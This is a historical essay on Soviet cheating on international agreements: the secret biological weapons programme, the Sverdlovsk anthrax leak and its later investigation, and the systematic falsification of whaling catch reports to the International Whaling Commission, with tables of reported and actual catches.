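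Soviet officials apparently had some faith in the disguise. *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (Shevardnadze, 1990), a draft of the foreign minister's reply to the US secretary of state, states, "We have no biological weapons," and offers visits to any biological facility the Americans had named. The officials may also have been bluffing, or have felt that a refusal would look worse.

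The stockpile was easier to give up because the standby plants could replace it within about a year. In November 1986 the Politburo was discussing biological weapons because it expected a future treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors into the country. According to Leitenberg, the plan was to destroy the stocks and keep the rest of the programme. That would have removed the most incriminating evidence with little loss of military capability. But the defence ministry and Biopreparat kept asking for extensions, and the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

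### What the programme had achieved by 1990

By 1990 the Soviet Union had proof-tested 13 agents, together with systems to deliver them, according to Leitenberg. In a memorandum to Gorbachev, Zaikov gave a similar number, "12 recipes and means for using them" by 1985. Zilinskas lists 15 agents for the period after 1972, four of which attack only livestock. The similar totals suggest about a dozen finished weapons, though these sources are not independent. Seven of the 15 are also on Zilinskas's list for the period before the expansion, so much of the later work was on germs the military already had.

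The expansion was supposed to use genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous, but in 1990 all the stocks still consisted of classical strains, which scientists had selected by older methods without altering their genes. According to the University of Maryland slides, newer agents had been tested and were ready, but "time and events caught up with program". If so, the scientists had more or less succeeded in the laboratory, but too late for the new weapons to enter the arsenal. A rival could not have counted on that timing, and another decade might have produced a very different stockpile.

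Delivery was a more basic weakness. The systems the military produced depended on aircraft, and none could reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska. Alibek has described a project to put biological weapons on a long-range missile. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead, and he notes in his slides that Alibek did not mention the project when American officials debriefed him. An earlier project seems to have begun in the 1970s and stalled.

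This weakens the case for the most ambitious purpose that former scientists suggested, spreading disease among Americans who had survived a nuclear war. Zilinskas calls that capability "theoretical". The realistic targets were Western Europe and China, which the Soviet Union could already destroy with nuclear weapons. He can still imagine a use for biological weapons in a European war, where an attacker might sicken the defenders of a port or an airfield and then capture it undamaged. The NATO countries were poorly prepared for such an attack, but it would have been a gamble because NATO could have replied with nuclear weapons.

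Secrecy also removed the programme's possible value as a deterrent, which Zilinskas counts as a drawback of hiding it. A government can deter an attack only with weapons that its enemy knows or suspects it has, and the Soviet Union had to deny having biological weapons. The weapons still offered the advantage of surprise, but this would have been useful only in a war that Soviet leaders badly wanted to avoid.

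CISSM's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the Leitenberg and Zilinskas history by Leitenberg's research centre at Maryland, concludes that the Soviet government spent billions of rubles on a programme that "added nothing to the country's security". That conclusion is probably close to right, but it is stated more confidently than the evidence allows. In a separate article, Zilinskas writes that the defence ministry's part of the programme was larger and more important than the civilian part, and that it remains unknown to outsiders. The ministry's files might contain a war plan that better explains the effort.

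The available evidence suggests that the Soviet Union gained little military advantage from nearly two decades of cheating. Knowing this would not have reassured other countries much. The weapons could still have killed enormous numbers of people, even if they were of doubtful use to Soviet generals, and the small gain had not stopped the Soviet Union from cheating.

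## What did Western governments know, and how did the truth come out?

According to NTI, American and British intelligence agencies suspected the Soviet Union of biological weapons work before the BWC took effect in 1975 but could not confirm it. They had identified several possible weapons sites, including Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk, Omutninsk, Berdsk, Pokrov and Aksu, but could not tell what work was done there. They were right about at least Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk.

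In 1971 smallpox broke out at Aralsk in Kazakhstan, reportedly because of a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island. Soviet health authorities kept the outbreak secret, and Western agencies do not seem to have heard of it at the time. They would have learned something about the programme from it, but they could not have called it a breach, because no state had yet signed the treaty.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

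In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980, one through a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt. In March, the US government said publicly that it suspected an accident at a military biological site and asked Moscow to explain. Diplomats were then meeting in Geneva for the first conference to review the BWC.

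*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) recounts the Soviet explanation. Articles in Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals said that anthrax had spread among livestock south of the city, and that people had fallen ill after eating contaminated meat or touching sick animals. This accounted for the deaths without a cloud of spores. Anthrax spores can enter the body through the skin, gut or lungs, but people very rarely catch the disease through the lungs in nature. Dozens of lung cases in one city would have pointed to a cloud, and the obvious source was the military laboratory.

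American officials had to rely on second-hand reports and their existing suspicions about a laboratory, without access to the city, patients or tissue samples. Some reports circulating in the West were also badly wrong. One article put the deaths as high as a thousand, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Researchers later documented about a fifteenth of that number.

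### The scientists who found the meat story plausible

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, asked Soviet officials to let independent scientists visit Sverdlovsk. The officials refused at first. When he tried again in 1986, they invited him to Moscow to talk to four doctors who had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the outbreak. Two of the doctors visited the United States in 1988 and presented figures to private and government specialists. They described 96 cases, 79 in the gut and 17 on the skin. All 64 deaths were among the gut cases.

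Meselson and three of his later co-authors attended those meetings. They found the visitors' case plausible but thought it needed more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of the illness.

They had some reason to think so. Anthrax had been present among animals in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cows had died of it that April. The city's response also matched the official story. Posters had warned people about uninspected meat, and officials at roadblocks had burned meat arriving from the south. Many local doctors may have believed what they told their patients. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four doctors Meselson met in Moscow, had worked in the intensive care unit for the victims and later helped write the study that disproved the meat story.

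But the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so nobody outside the Soviet government could check the figures. The American scientists gave too much weight to witnesses whose government controlled what they could say and see. Meselson did keep asking to visit the city, and the visit eventually settled the question.

### What the team found in 1992 and 1993

From 1990, Russian newspapers and magazines printed interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted that meat had caused the outbreak. Late in 1991 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, told an adviser to find out what had caused it. The adviser gave Meselson's team letters of introduction, and a local university invited them. The team visited in June 1992 and August 1993.

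The first strong evidence came from Russian pathologists who had carried out autopsies in 1979 and still had notes and specimens. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that this material showed the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. That ruled out meat as the cause of those deaths, but it did not establish where the spores had come from.

To find the source, Meselson and colleagues had to work out who had fallen ill and where each person had been. They started from a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and hospital lists, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families. They removed three names because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man.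 This left 66 deaths and 11 survivors, or 77 cases.

The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 people, some of whom had survived. They mapped where each had probably spent their days in the week of 2 April 1979. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19, the military biological facility, to the southern edge of the city. Three more people lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

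Five reservists helped to fix the date. They lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but had attended classes at Compound 32, an army base just south of Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. The first recorded illness began on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport show a north wind blowing along the line of the strip for most of 2 April. The wind came from that direction less than 2 per cent of the time during the rest of the month.

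The animal deaths that had made the meat story believable turned out to be evidence for the leak. Livestock had died in six villages south of the city, all on the same line as the human cases and up to 50 kilometres away. In Abramovo, the farthest village, seven sheep and a cow died, starting on 5 April.

A Russian official in charge of disarmament objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close to the compound than farther away. The team answered with a standard model of how a cloud disperses. As a cloud drifts, it thins but also widens, so it reaches more people at a lower dose. They calculated that between 300 metres and 3 kilometres from the source, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only 4. The number of cases could therefore decline slowly with distance. The team could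 not explain why no victim was younger than 24, though they thought older people might be more susceptible.

The researchers estimated that the cloud had contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. Such a small quantity could have escaped from either a weapons plant or a laboratory doing work the treaty allowed. Officials at the facility told Russian journalists that in 1979 they had been developing a better vaccine and knew of no leak. The study established where the spores came from, but did not determine what the staff had been doing or what had gone wrong.

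Later accounts partly explain the accident. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and that the machines then ran for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* also attributes the accident to a miscommunication about a filter that staff had removed for cleaning.

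Researchers have also recovered the bacterium's DNA from the tissue of two victims (*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*). Miller, in *anthrax mystery*, reports that Paul Keim, who led the team, called the bacterium "an ordinary strain", similar to those that Soviet and Chinese scientists had used for vaccines. This doesn't show whether it came from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons plant, because the Soviet weapons stocks also consisted of ordinary strains. Outsiders needed people from inside the programme to tell them its purpose.

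### Yellow rain

The United States made a second accusation while the first was still in dispute. In September 1981 the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said the United States had physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies in Southeast Asia were using toxins supplied or sponsored by Moscow. The BWC covers toxins, so he was also alleging a breach. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, followed by sickness and death, and similar reports came from Cambodia. An American laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds that can grow on grain, in a few samples.

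Scientists examined the yellow spots under a microscope and found a great deal of pollen. Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a biologist who studied bees, argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests together and defecate in flight. In 1984 they went to Thailand and saw a shower of bee droppings. British and US Army laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm that the toxins were present.

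The bees are a better explanation for the spots than for the illnesses. Some refugees may have suffered from ordinary diseases or from other weapons. Some researchers still think the US government was at least partly right, and the government has never withdrawn the charge. But the physical evidence Haig announced was weak, and most scientists who have studied the matter reject it.

This made the Sverdlovsk accusation harder to judge. In 1985 the public could not inspect the evidence for either claim and might reasonably have judged the claims by the record of the people making them. Those who trusted Meselson over the US government would probably have been right about yellow rain and wrong about Sverdlovsk, and those who trusted the government would have had the opposite result.

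The US government formally told Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was not complying with the BWC. It did not lodge a complaint with the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet programme kept growing for several more years.

### A director defects

Pasechnik, the head of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Some accounts put this in March, but Leitenberg dates it to late October. The later date is more plausible because the British and American governments first protested jointly in the spring of 1990 and would have had little reason to wait a year.

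Pasechnik told British and American officials that Biopreparat was a weapons organisation and described the programme's size. The two governments had suspected a violation for more than a decade, but according to NTI they now realised they had underestimated it. Pasechnik knew the civilian side well and could explain what its scientists were trying to make, which officials could not learn from satellite photographs.

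Relying on one defector, Pasechnik, was risky because he might have exaggerated to please his hosts, and American officials had already been embarrassed once over toxins. But he named institutes and projects, so the two governments could ask Moscow specific questions and request visits to particular places.

### Fifteen approaches to Moscow

The United States and Britain jointly asked the Soviet government to end the programme. Leitenberg dates this request to mid-March 1990, but mid-May is more likely, because his own count of Western approaches begins in May, the same month as Zaikov's memorandum to Gorbachev about the programme.

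American and British leaders and officials raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, their foreign ministers and their ambassadors in Moscow all took part, but they did not get the programme closed.

Gorbachev repeatedly denied to Bush, Thatcher and the US secretary of state, James Baker, that the programme existed. Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that he knew it did. Even if his officials hid part of it from him, he knew his denials were false.

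It is less clear whether Gorbachev could have stopped the work. NTI reports that he tried to shut the programme down but lacked enough control over the military and the Politburo. Leitenberg describes these months as the weakest of his time in office. The Warsaw Pact was dissolving, Germany was reuniting, Moscow was short of food, and several Soviet republics were demanding independence. Gorbachev had moved closer to the hardliners in the Kremlin, some of whom tried to overthrow him in August 1991. Fighting the generals over a programme that officially did not exist would have been dangerous for him.

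Bush and Thatcher also had reasons for caution. They wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and on reducing nuclear and conventional forces, and a public scandal could have helped his opponents. Probably for these reasons, they pressed the Soviets mostly in private. But the US government repeated its general accusation publicly in its 1990 report to Congress on Soviet compliance and at the BWC review conference in 1991.

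### Visits that settled nothing

In January 1991, after Shevardnadze offered to allow visits, a team of American and British experts went to four Biopreparat institutes, including Obolensk, Vector and Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad. Their hosts denied any violation. A Soviet delegation made the return visit in December 1991, and Moscow then accused the United States of continuing its own weapons programme.

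Both governments could therefore claim that the visits supported them. The Western experts had Pasechnik's information and did not believe their hosts, but they had no agreed procedure for demanding documents or samples and no neutral body to judge what they had seen. The Soviet side had also been able to prepare for more than a year since Pasechnik's defection.

According to NTI, the military had already secretly buried large quantities of anthrax on Vozrozhdeniye Island in 1988, in case foreign inspectors came. It had not sterilised the material properly, and an American-funded project dug it up in 2002 to decontaminate it. Leitenberg says the destruction of the stockpile began a year after the burial, so the military may have started by hiding some stocks.

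Alibek, who had been on the December trip, defected the following year. He knew about more of Biopreparat's projects than Pasechnik did, and American officials questioned him at length. He said that Russia was keeping parts of the programme going. His account agreed with Pasechnik's on the main point, which made it much harder to dismiss either man. But both had worked for Biopreparat, so Western governments still knew little about the military institutes.

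### Yeltsin's admission

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Yeltsin, now leading an independent Russia, had less reason than Gorbachev to protect Soviet secrets, though he had been a senior Soviet official himself. Under American pressure, he publicly admitted that an offensive programme had continued until March 1992. On 11 April he issued a decree banning such work.

Yeltsin was also the first leader to contradict the meat story. In May 1992 a Moscow newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He gave no details. The chairman of the committee he had set up to oversee biological and chemical disarmament then said he doubted this and promised another investigation. Its results had not appeared when Meselson and colleagues published their study two years later.

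Russia's official declaration disclosed much less than the president had. In 1991 the parties to the BWC had agreed to include past weapons programmes in their yearly exchange of information, but Russia's 1992 declaration left out Biopreparat, the Sverdlovsk accident and the work on genetic engineering. NTI cites reports that Russian generals who wanted to continue the programme had undermined the declaration.

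Yeltsin promised Bush and John Major, by then the British prime minister, that he would dismiss the officers who had run the programme. Leitenberg says Yeltsin did not dismiss them, and that they had advised him in January 1992 to keep the programme going. Some of them took charge of Russia's work on biological defence and of the commission that was supposed to supervise disarmament. Yeltsin seems to have thought that a decree would be enough, but the people who had to carry it out had spent their careers hiding the programme.

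### Why the three-power inspections failed

More defectors came forward, and one reportedly told the British that weapons work was continuing in defiance of Yeltsin's orders. The United States and Britain confronted Russia, and in September 1992 the three governments signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. The agreement provided for visits to biological sites, so that each side could check the others, and for cooperation in converting former weapons institutes.

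The governments began with visits to non-military sites. They still had to negotiate the terms for visits to military sites, and they never agreed on them. Leitenberg says Russian teams "ran these negotiations into the ground" between 1993 and 1996, when the talks ended. He also blames Yeltsin, who lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton.

NTI gives a broader set of reasons. The visits that took place had problems, and other business between the governments seemed more pressing. The visits were also mutual, which gave Russian officials a ready reply whenever the Americans or British asked for more access. But Russian obstruction still seems to have been the main cause, because the defence ministry had the most to hide and the strongest reason to delay, and access to its laboratories remained unsettled.

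Western funding gave foreigners access to some sites that the agreement had not opened. The United States spent almost $800 million between 1997 and 2009 on reducing biological threats in the former Soviet republics, about $100 million of it in Russia. American and European programmes paid weapons scientists to do civilian research and helped to convert their institutes. Foreign partners could then regularly visit the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, and Leitenberg is satisfied that these turned to legitimate work. The defence ministry's laboratories stayed closed. Senator Richard Lugar, who had sponsored the law behind the American programme, once travelled to the military institute at Kirov after hints that he would be let in, but officials turned him away at the last minute.

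### What Russia says now

Russia has since gone back on Yeltsin's admission. After Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials began to say that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive and had broken no law, according to Zilinskas. The U.S. State Department (2025) says in its annual report on compliance with arms control treaties that Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. A Russian scientist who repeated what Pasechnik told the British would now risk prosecution.

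The Russian government also still accuses Ukraine of breaking the BWC, a charge it took to the Security Council in 2022. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the general in charge of Russia's biological defence troops cited American intelligence papers released in June 2026 as further evidence. The papers included a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied the germs behind plague, anthrax and Ebola, among other diseases. Since the treaty lets public health laboratories study such germs, the map would support the charge only alongside evidence that somebody there was working on weapons.

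NTI lists four Russian military institutes that remain closed to foreign visitors, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and St Petersburg. Leitenberg counts three major ones. The anthrax escaped from the Yekaterinburg site in 1979, and no outsider has been able to establish what its staff do today.

A death in October 2026 showed how much foreign governments still depend on what Russian officials choose to tell them. A 28-year-old employee of the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of severe pneumonia. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) cited media reports and a regional leader's statement. Russian health officials then denied that it was plague and said they did not know what had caused the pneumonia. Young's *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (2026) found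 that a researcher at the institute with the same surname and initial had co-written a paper on the plague bacterium earlier that year.

The US government formally asked Moscow for more information, Knox reported in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026). The World Health Organization (WHO) said on 7 October that it had too little information to fully assess the risk, according to ABC News' *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died* (2026). Russia told WHO there had been no laboratory accident and that tests on the worker and her contacts had found no dangerous germs. WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) reported no sign that the illness was spreading, but still no confirmed diagnosis.

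None of this suggests weapons work. Plague occurs naturally around Irkutsk, and the institute exists to study it. Russia also answered WHO's questions within days, whereas the Soviet government took about a year to explain Sverdlovsk in print. But outsiders had no independent test results to check Russia's answers against.

American judgments of Russian compliance have become harsher since 2010. That year the US government reported "no indications" that Russia's dual-use research had a forbidden purpose, and in 2013 it said the purpose was unclear. In its April 2025 report, it said that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It described the programme as highly capable, and able to produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes.

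The public evidence in the report does not fully support that conclusion. The report cites costly renovations at Sergiyev Posad, which continued in 2024, and Russia's failure to declare its military sites in the yearly exchange of information. A government might renovate a virus laboratory for defence, and it might hide one from habit or to protect defensive secrets. The State Department may have much better evidence that it cannot publish. Russia has used the weakness of the public evidence to dismiss the charges. When the 2021 edition appeared, its foreign ministry complained of a "lack of any conclusive evidence" and called the report "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

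The American accusation deserves more weight than it would against a country with no such history. Russia inherited the institutes and many of the officers, and has never let outsiders check that the military part of the programme ended. Its Soviet predecessor falsely denied the programme's existence for some fifteen years. Still, the US government has been wrong about a biological weapons accusation before, and outsiders cannot settle this one from published documents. The two governments did not discuss the accusation in 2024.

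## How did Soviet whaling fleets falsify their catches, and with what effect?

Historians know far more about the whaling fraud than about the weapons programme. The Soviet fisheries ministry kept true catch figures, and most of its secret reports survived in Russian archives. Researchers can therefore compare the fleets' actual catches with those the Soviet Union reported to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), often for a single ship and season.

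### Targets that rose with the catch

The main motive was the bonuses the state paid whalers for meeting their targets. According to *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, the State Planning Committee gave each fleet five-year, annual and monthly targets. A crew earned a bonus of 25 per cent of salary for meeting its target and 60 per cent for beating it by 20 per cent. On one fleet in 1964 the average basic salary was 300 roubles a month, so the monthly bonus was worth about 75 or 180 roubles. A crew that fell slightly short got no bonus, which made the last few whales of the month very valuable.

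Whaling was among the best-paid work in the Soviet Union, and people competed for the jobs. Captains who missed their targets risked demotion, and a fleet might not rehire a poorly rated worker. The government inspectors on board earned the same bonuses as the whalers.

Planners often set the next year's target at or near whatever the fleet had just achieved. In 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons and produced about 141,900. The ministry raised the target to 138,150 tons for the following season, and the fleet produced about 154,000. Targets set this way normally give workers a reason to hold back. Some whalers may have done so, since in both seasons the fleet finished only 10 to 12 per cent over target, well short of the level that earned the higher bonus. But monthly bonuses and competition between fleets encouraged them to keep killing whales, and in 1966–67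 the same fleet beat its target by 36 per cent.

The main target was the raw weight of the whales caught, not the oil and meat made from them. The ministry measured fishing the same way, which made more sense because a fishing fleet uses nearly the whole fish. Crews could not weigh a whale, so they measured its length and looked up the weight in a table. Protected whales counted toward the target. So did carcasses that had rotted on the way to the factory ship, which crews sometimes measured and threw straight overboard.

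### When legal whales ran short

By the mid-1960s the fleets could not meet their targets legally. In 1966 the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok*, which hunted in the North Pacific, wrote that the fleet had caught 4,391 of its 6,006 whales (73 per cent) in violation of the rules, and it still missed its target. They explained that they had allowed every violation because the fleet could not have met the target with legal catches alone.

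The next year the same fleet missed its target for August. In September it went to the Sea of Okhotsk, found a group of right whales off Sakhalin Island and killed 126 of them. According to the inspectors, the whole group was gone within a week, and the fleet beat its September output target by 69 per cent. Over the season, 68 per cent of its catch was illegal. The inspectors imposed fines or warnings over 618 whales, including only one of the 132 right whales the fleet had killed. The fines totalled 780 roubles, about a fifth of a whaler's average annual salary.

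Inspectors could stop illegal hunting when someone senior supported them. Ivashchenko and Clapham recount that in 1968 the *Dalniy Vostok* received two coded telegrams at the same time. In one, the first deputy fisheries minister called it unacceptable to go on killing illegal whales. The other contained a suggestion that the fleet add 12,000 tons to its target. After the inspectors gave the captains their strictest warnings, the captains avoided groups containing nursing females, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. Then, under pressure to meet the plan, the fleet went back to killing undersized whales and nursing mothers.

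Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist on the *Sovetskaya Ukraina*, complained in person to the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov. Clapham and Ivashchenko report his memory of the meeting in *A Whale of a Deception*. Ishkov offered to stop the illegal whaling the next day if the biologists could tell him what would replace the whale products in the Five-Year Plan. When Mikhalev said that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov answered that the grandchildren were not the people who could remove him from his job.

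Clapham and Ivashchenko describe the illegal catches as a "carefully planned official strategy". The ministry certainly knew about them. In the early 1960s, officials at a whaling meeting in Moscow heard that 60 per cent of the whales killed by Soviet fleets in the Antarctic were taken in breach of the rules. But this could have happened without anyone in Moscow wanting to break the whaling convention. The planners wanted tonnage and the whalers wanted their bonuses, and false reports allowed both to get them while the Soviet Union remained a member of the IWC.

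Officials gave whalers who asked questions a justification much like the one the KGB gave weapons scientists. They said that the other whaling countries were cheating too, and that capitalists would kill any whale a Soviet crew spared. The claim about cheating was partly true, since Japanese coastal stations also falsified their records, but researchers have found no evidence of fraud there on the Soviet scale.

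### How a protected whale became a legal one

The falsification started from accurate records. For each whale, the crew or a scientist filled in a form called a "whale passport". One side recorded where and when the catcher boat had killed the whale, and the other gave details such as its sex, length and stomach contents. The staff had little reason to lie on this form because the state classified all true catch data as secret, including doctoral theses based on the data.

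The inspector and the Engineer of Whaling then "cleaned" the figures every day or every week. The Engineer was an officer who plotted the positions of the catcher boats and arranged the collection of dead whales. They deleted protected whales or replaced them with legal species. They also deleted calves, nursing mothers, whales far below the minimum length, and baleen whales killed north of 40 degrees south in the Southern Hemisphere. They left in a few minor violations to make the record look realistic.

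If a whale was slightly under the minimum length, Soviet whalers added half a metre or a metre to its recorded length. This increased its calculated weight, so they sometimes recorded a larger whale as shorter to compensate. They also recorded female sperm whales as males, because most females were below the minimum length.

The fleets sent their figures to the ministry in Moscow, which combined them before reporting to the international statistics bureau in Norway. One former inspector recalled that fleets sometimes sent false figures directly to the bureau. Ivashchenko and colleagues think this is less likely, because someone had to make sure the fleets' combined total did not exceed the Soviet quota.

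Some Soviet reports left out large numbers of whales. On its way to the Antarctic in November 1966, the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet turned into the Arabian Sea and killed more than 300 whales in about two weeks, most of them protected humpback and blue whales. For the whole 1966–67 season, the Soviet government reported a catch of 2,727 whales, all of legal species, when the fleet had actually taken 5,127.

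When officials left illegally caught whales out of the reports, they still had to account for the oil and meat, which they did partly by inventing legal catches. The *Dalniy Vostok*'s inspectors described some of the substitutions in 1967: an undersized fin whale was recorded as a full-sized sei whale, a blue whale as a fin whale, and a right whale as two humpbacks.

The fleet's own records for that year seem to fit this description. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, a study of corrected figures by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, compares the fleet's production report with its scientific and inspection reports. The production report lists 267 humpbacks and no right whales, while the other two list 36 humpbacks and 132 right whales. Recording each right whale as two humpbacks would have added 264 humpbacks to the production report, which lists 231 more than the other two.

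The comparison also shows that officials falsified some reports meant only for Soviet readers. Nobody has fully explained why they falsified reports that were already secret. The fleet may have been trying to keep the average size of its whales consistent with the figures used to set its target. Where the reports disagree, Ivashchenko and colleagues use the scientific or inspection figures, which former whalers told them were the true ones. For some fleets and years only a production report survives, so a few of the corrected totals may still be too low.

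Recording the true species could also reveal where a fleet had been. The first whale Mikhalev saw on deck, in 1964, was a Bryde's whale from the Gulf of Aden. The senior biologist entered it in the official log as a sei whale because the ship's political officer had told him to. The two species look alike, but Bryde's whales live in warm water and the fleet was supposed to hunt only in the Antarctic. The true catch went into a second, secret log.

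The fleets kept falsifying catches after foreign observers came aboard in 1972. On the *Sovetskaya Ukraina*, crews might kill three minke whales and record them as two larger ones. They called the unrecorded animals "green whales". They also recorded "air whales", which nobody had caught, to meet a target for a particular area or account for the ship's products. They tried not to invent too many, because the ministry might raise the next year's target.

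### Reported and actual catches

The table gives the totals that Ivashchenko and Clapham published in 2014. They cover 1946–86 in the Antarctic and 1948–79 in the North Pacific.

| Species | Antarctic, reported | Antarctic, actual | North Pacific, reported | North Pacific, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 157,680 |
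| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | 686 | 689 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Bryde's | 19 | 1,468 | 3,517 | 3,466 |
| Gray | – | – | 1 | 149 |
| Bowhead | – | – | 0 | 145 |
| Other | 1,539 | 1,405 | 549 | 547 |
| Total | 185,768 | 338,336 | 169,615 | 194,177 |

In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported about one humpback for every 18 it killed. It covered for illegal catches by over-reporting legal species, namely fin whales in both the Antarctic and the North Pacific, and sei whales in the North Pacific. In 1970, Soviet fleets killed 93 sei whales in the North Pacific and reported 782.

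The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested that the Soviet fleets also over-reported catches to close the Antarctic season early, which would have sent rival fleets home and left the Soviets to hunt alone. Ivashchenko and Clapham checked this only briefly, but the over-reporting did not look large enough to have shortened a season.

The reported and actual totals in the table differ by 177,130 whales, but the same article also gives the difference as 178,726. The two figures differ mainly because researchers have to estimate the true sperm whale catch for a few fleets and years. The table allows for about 4,000 missing sperm whales, while the higher figure uses the North Pacific study's estimate of 5,600, which adds 1,606. The article also gives the reported Antarctic total as both 185,768 and 185,778. The species figures add up to the first number, so the second is probably a slip. It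 lowers the higher figure by ten, which leaves a difference of 1,596. The archive reports have since replaced the older estimate of more than 200,000 in *A Whale of a Deception*.

Both totals understate the deception because the invented whales cancel out some of the missing ones. The table's figures for each species show that the fleets left about 190,000 whales out of their reports and added about 13,000 invented ones. Neither number includes whales that the fleets caught illegally and reported with a false sex or length.

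Soviet fleets also underreported some legal catches. In 1962 they killed 1,823 humpbacks in the North Pacific, where hunting them was still legal, but reported only 1,215. Officials may have feared that reporting such a sharp increase in catches would attract criticism.

The false figures also misled historians. Tønnessen and Johnsen, who wrote a standard history of modern whaling, calculated that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it. They did not know that the fleets were catching many more whales than reported. Internal reports suggest that the big new fleets made a profit until the end of the 1960s, at least by Soviet accounting, which used prices set by the state.

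Whalers killed about 3 million whales worldwide in the twentieth century, according to NOAA Fisheries (2015), the US government's fisheries agency. The unreported Soviet catch was about 6 per cent of that, but its effects were disproportionately large because the fleets took many of these whales within a few years from populations that were already small.

### The 1962–63 Antarctic season

In 1962 the five countries whaling in the Antarctic agreed to divide the catch limit. Japan was to have 33 per cent, Norway 32, the Soviet Union 20, Britain 9 and the Netherlands 6. The limit was 15,000 blue whale units, a measure that weighted each species by its oil yield, so the Soviet share came to 3,000 units.

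In the 1962–63 season the Soviet fleets took 4,353 units, 45 per cent more than their share. All countries together took 12,844, so the Soviet Union had about 34 per cent of the actual catch instead of the agreed 20.

Humpbacks account for most of the excess of 1,353 units. Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues, in *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union*, put the Soviet humpback catch that season at 2,931, or 1,172 units at 2.5 humpbacks to a unit. The fleets took at least 1,491 of these whales in areas the IWC had closed to humpback hunting.

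The other four countries were entitled to 12,000 units between them but caught only about 8,500. The limit was too high for anyone to reach, so the Soviet Union had not used up the others' allowance. But its fleets had been taking whales that those countries might have found, both that season and in earlier ones. Those countries had also spent three years negotiating over shares that the Soviet Union then ignored.

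### The humpbacks run out

The worst damage to humpbacks came just before this. In 1952 the IWC had cut the Antarctic humpback season to three days, but in 1959–60 the *Slava* fleet hunted humpbacks for almost the whole whaling season, and they made up 92 per cent of its catch. In that season and the next, the Soviet fleets killed 25,474 humpbacks, more than nine times as many as the Soviet Union reported for 1946 to 1973. About 20,000 of them came from the waters south of eastern Australia and New Zealand.

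Humpbacks feed in the Antarctic in summer and swim north along the Australian and New Zealand coasts to breed, so shore stations on those coasts soon ran out of whales. Tangalooma in Queensland caught its full quota of 660 in 1960, then 591 in 1961 and 68 in 1962. New Zealand's catch fell from 361 to 80 to 32 over the same three years. Norfolk Island had a quota of 170 in 1962 and caught four whales. The stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand closed.

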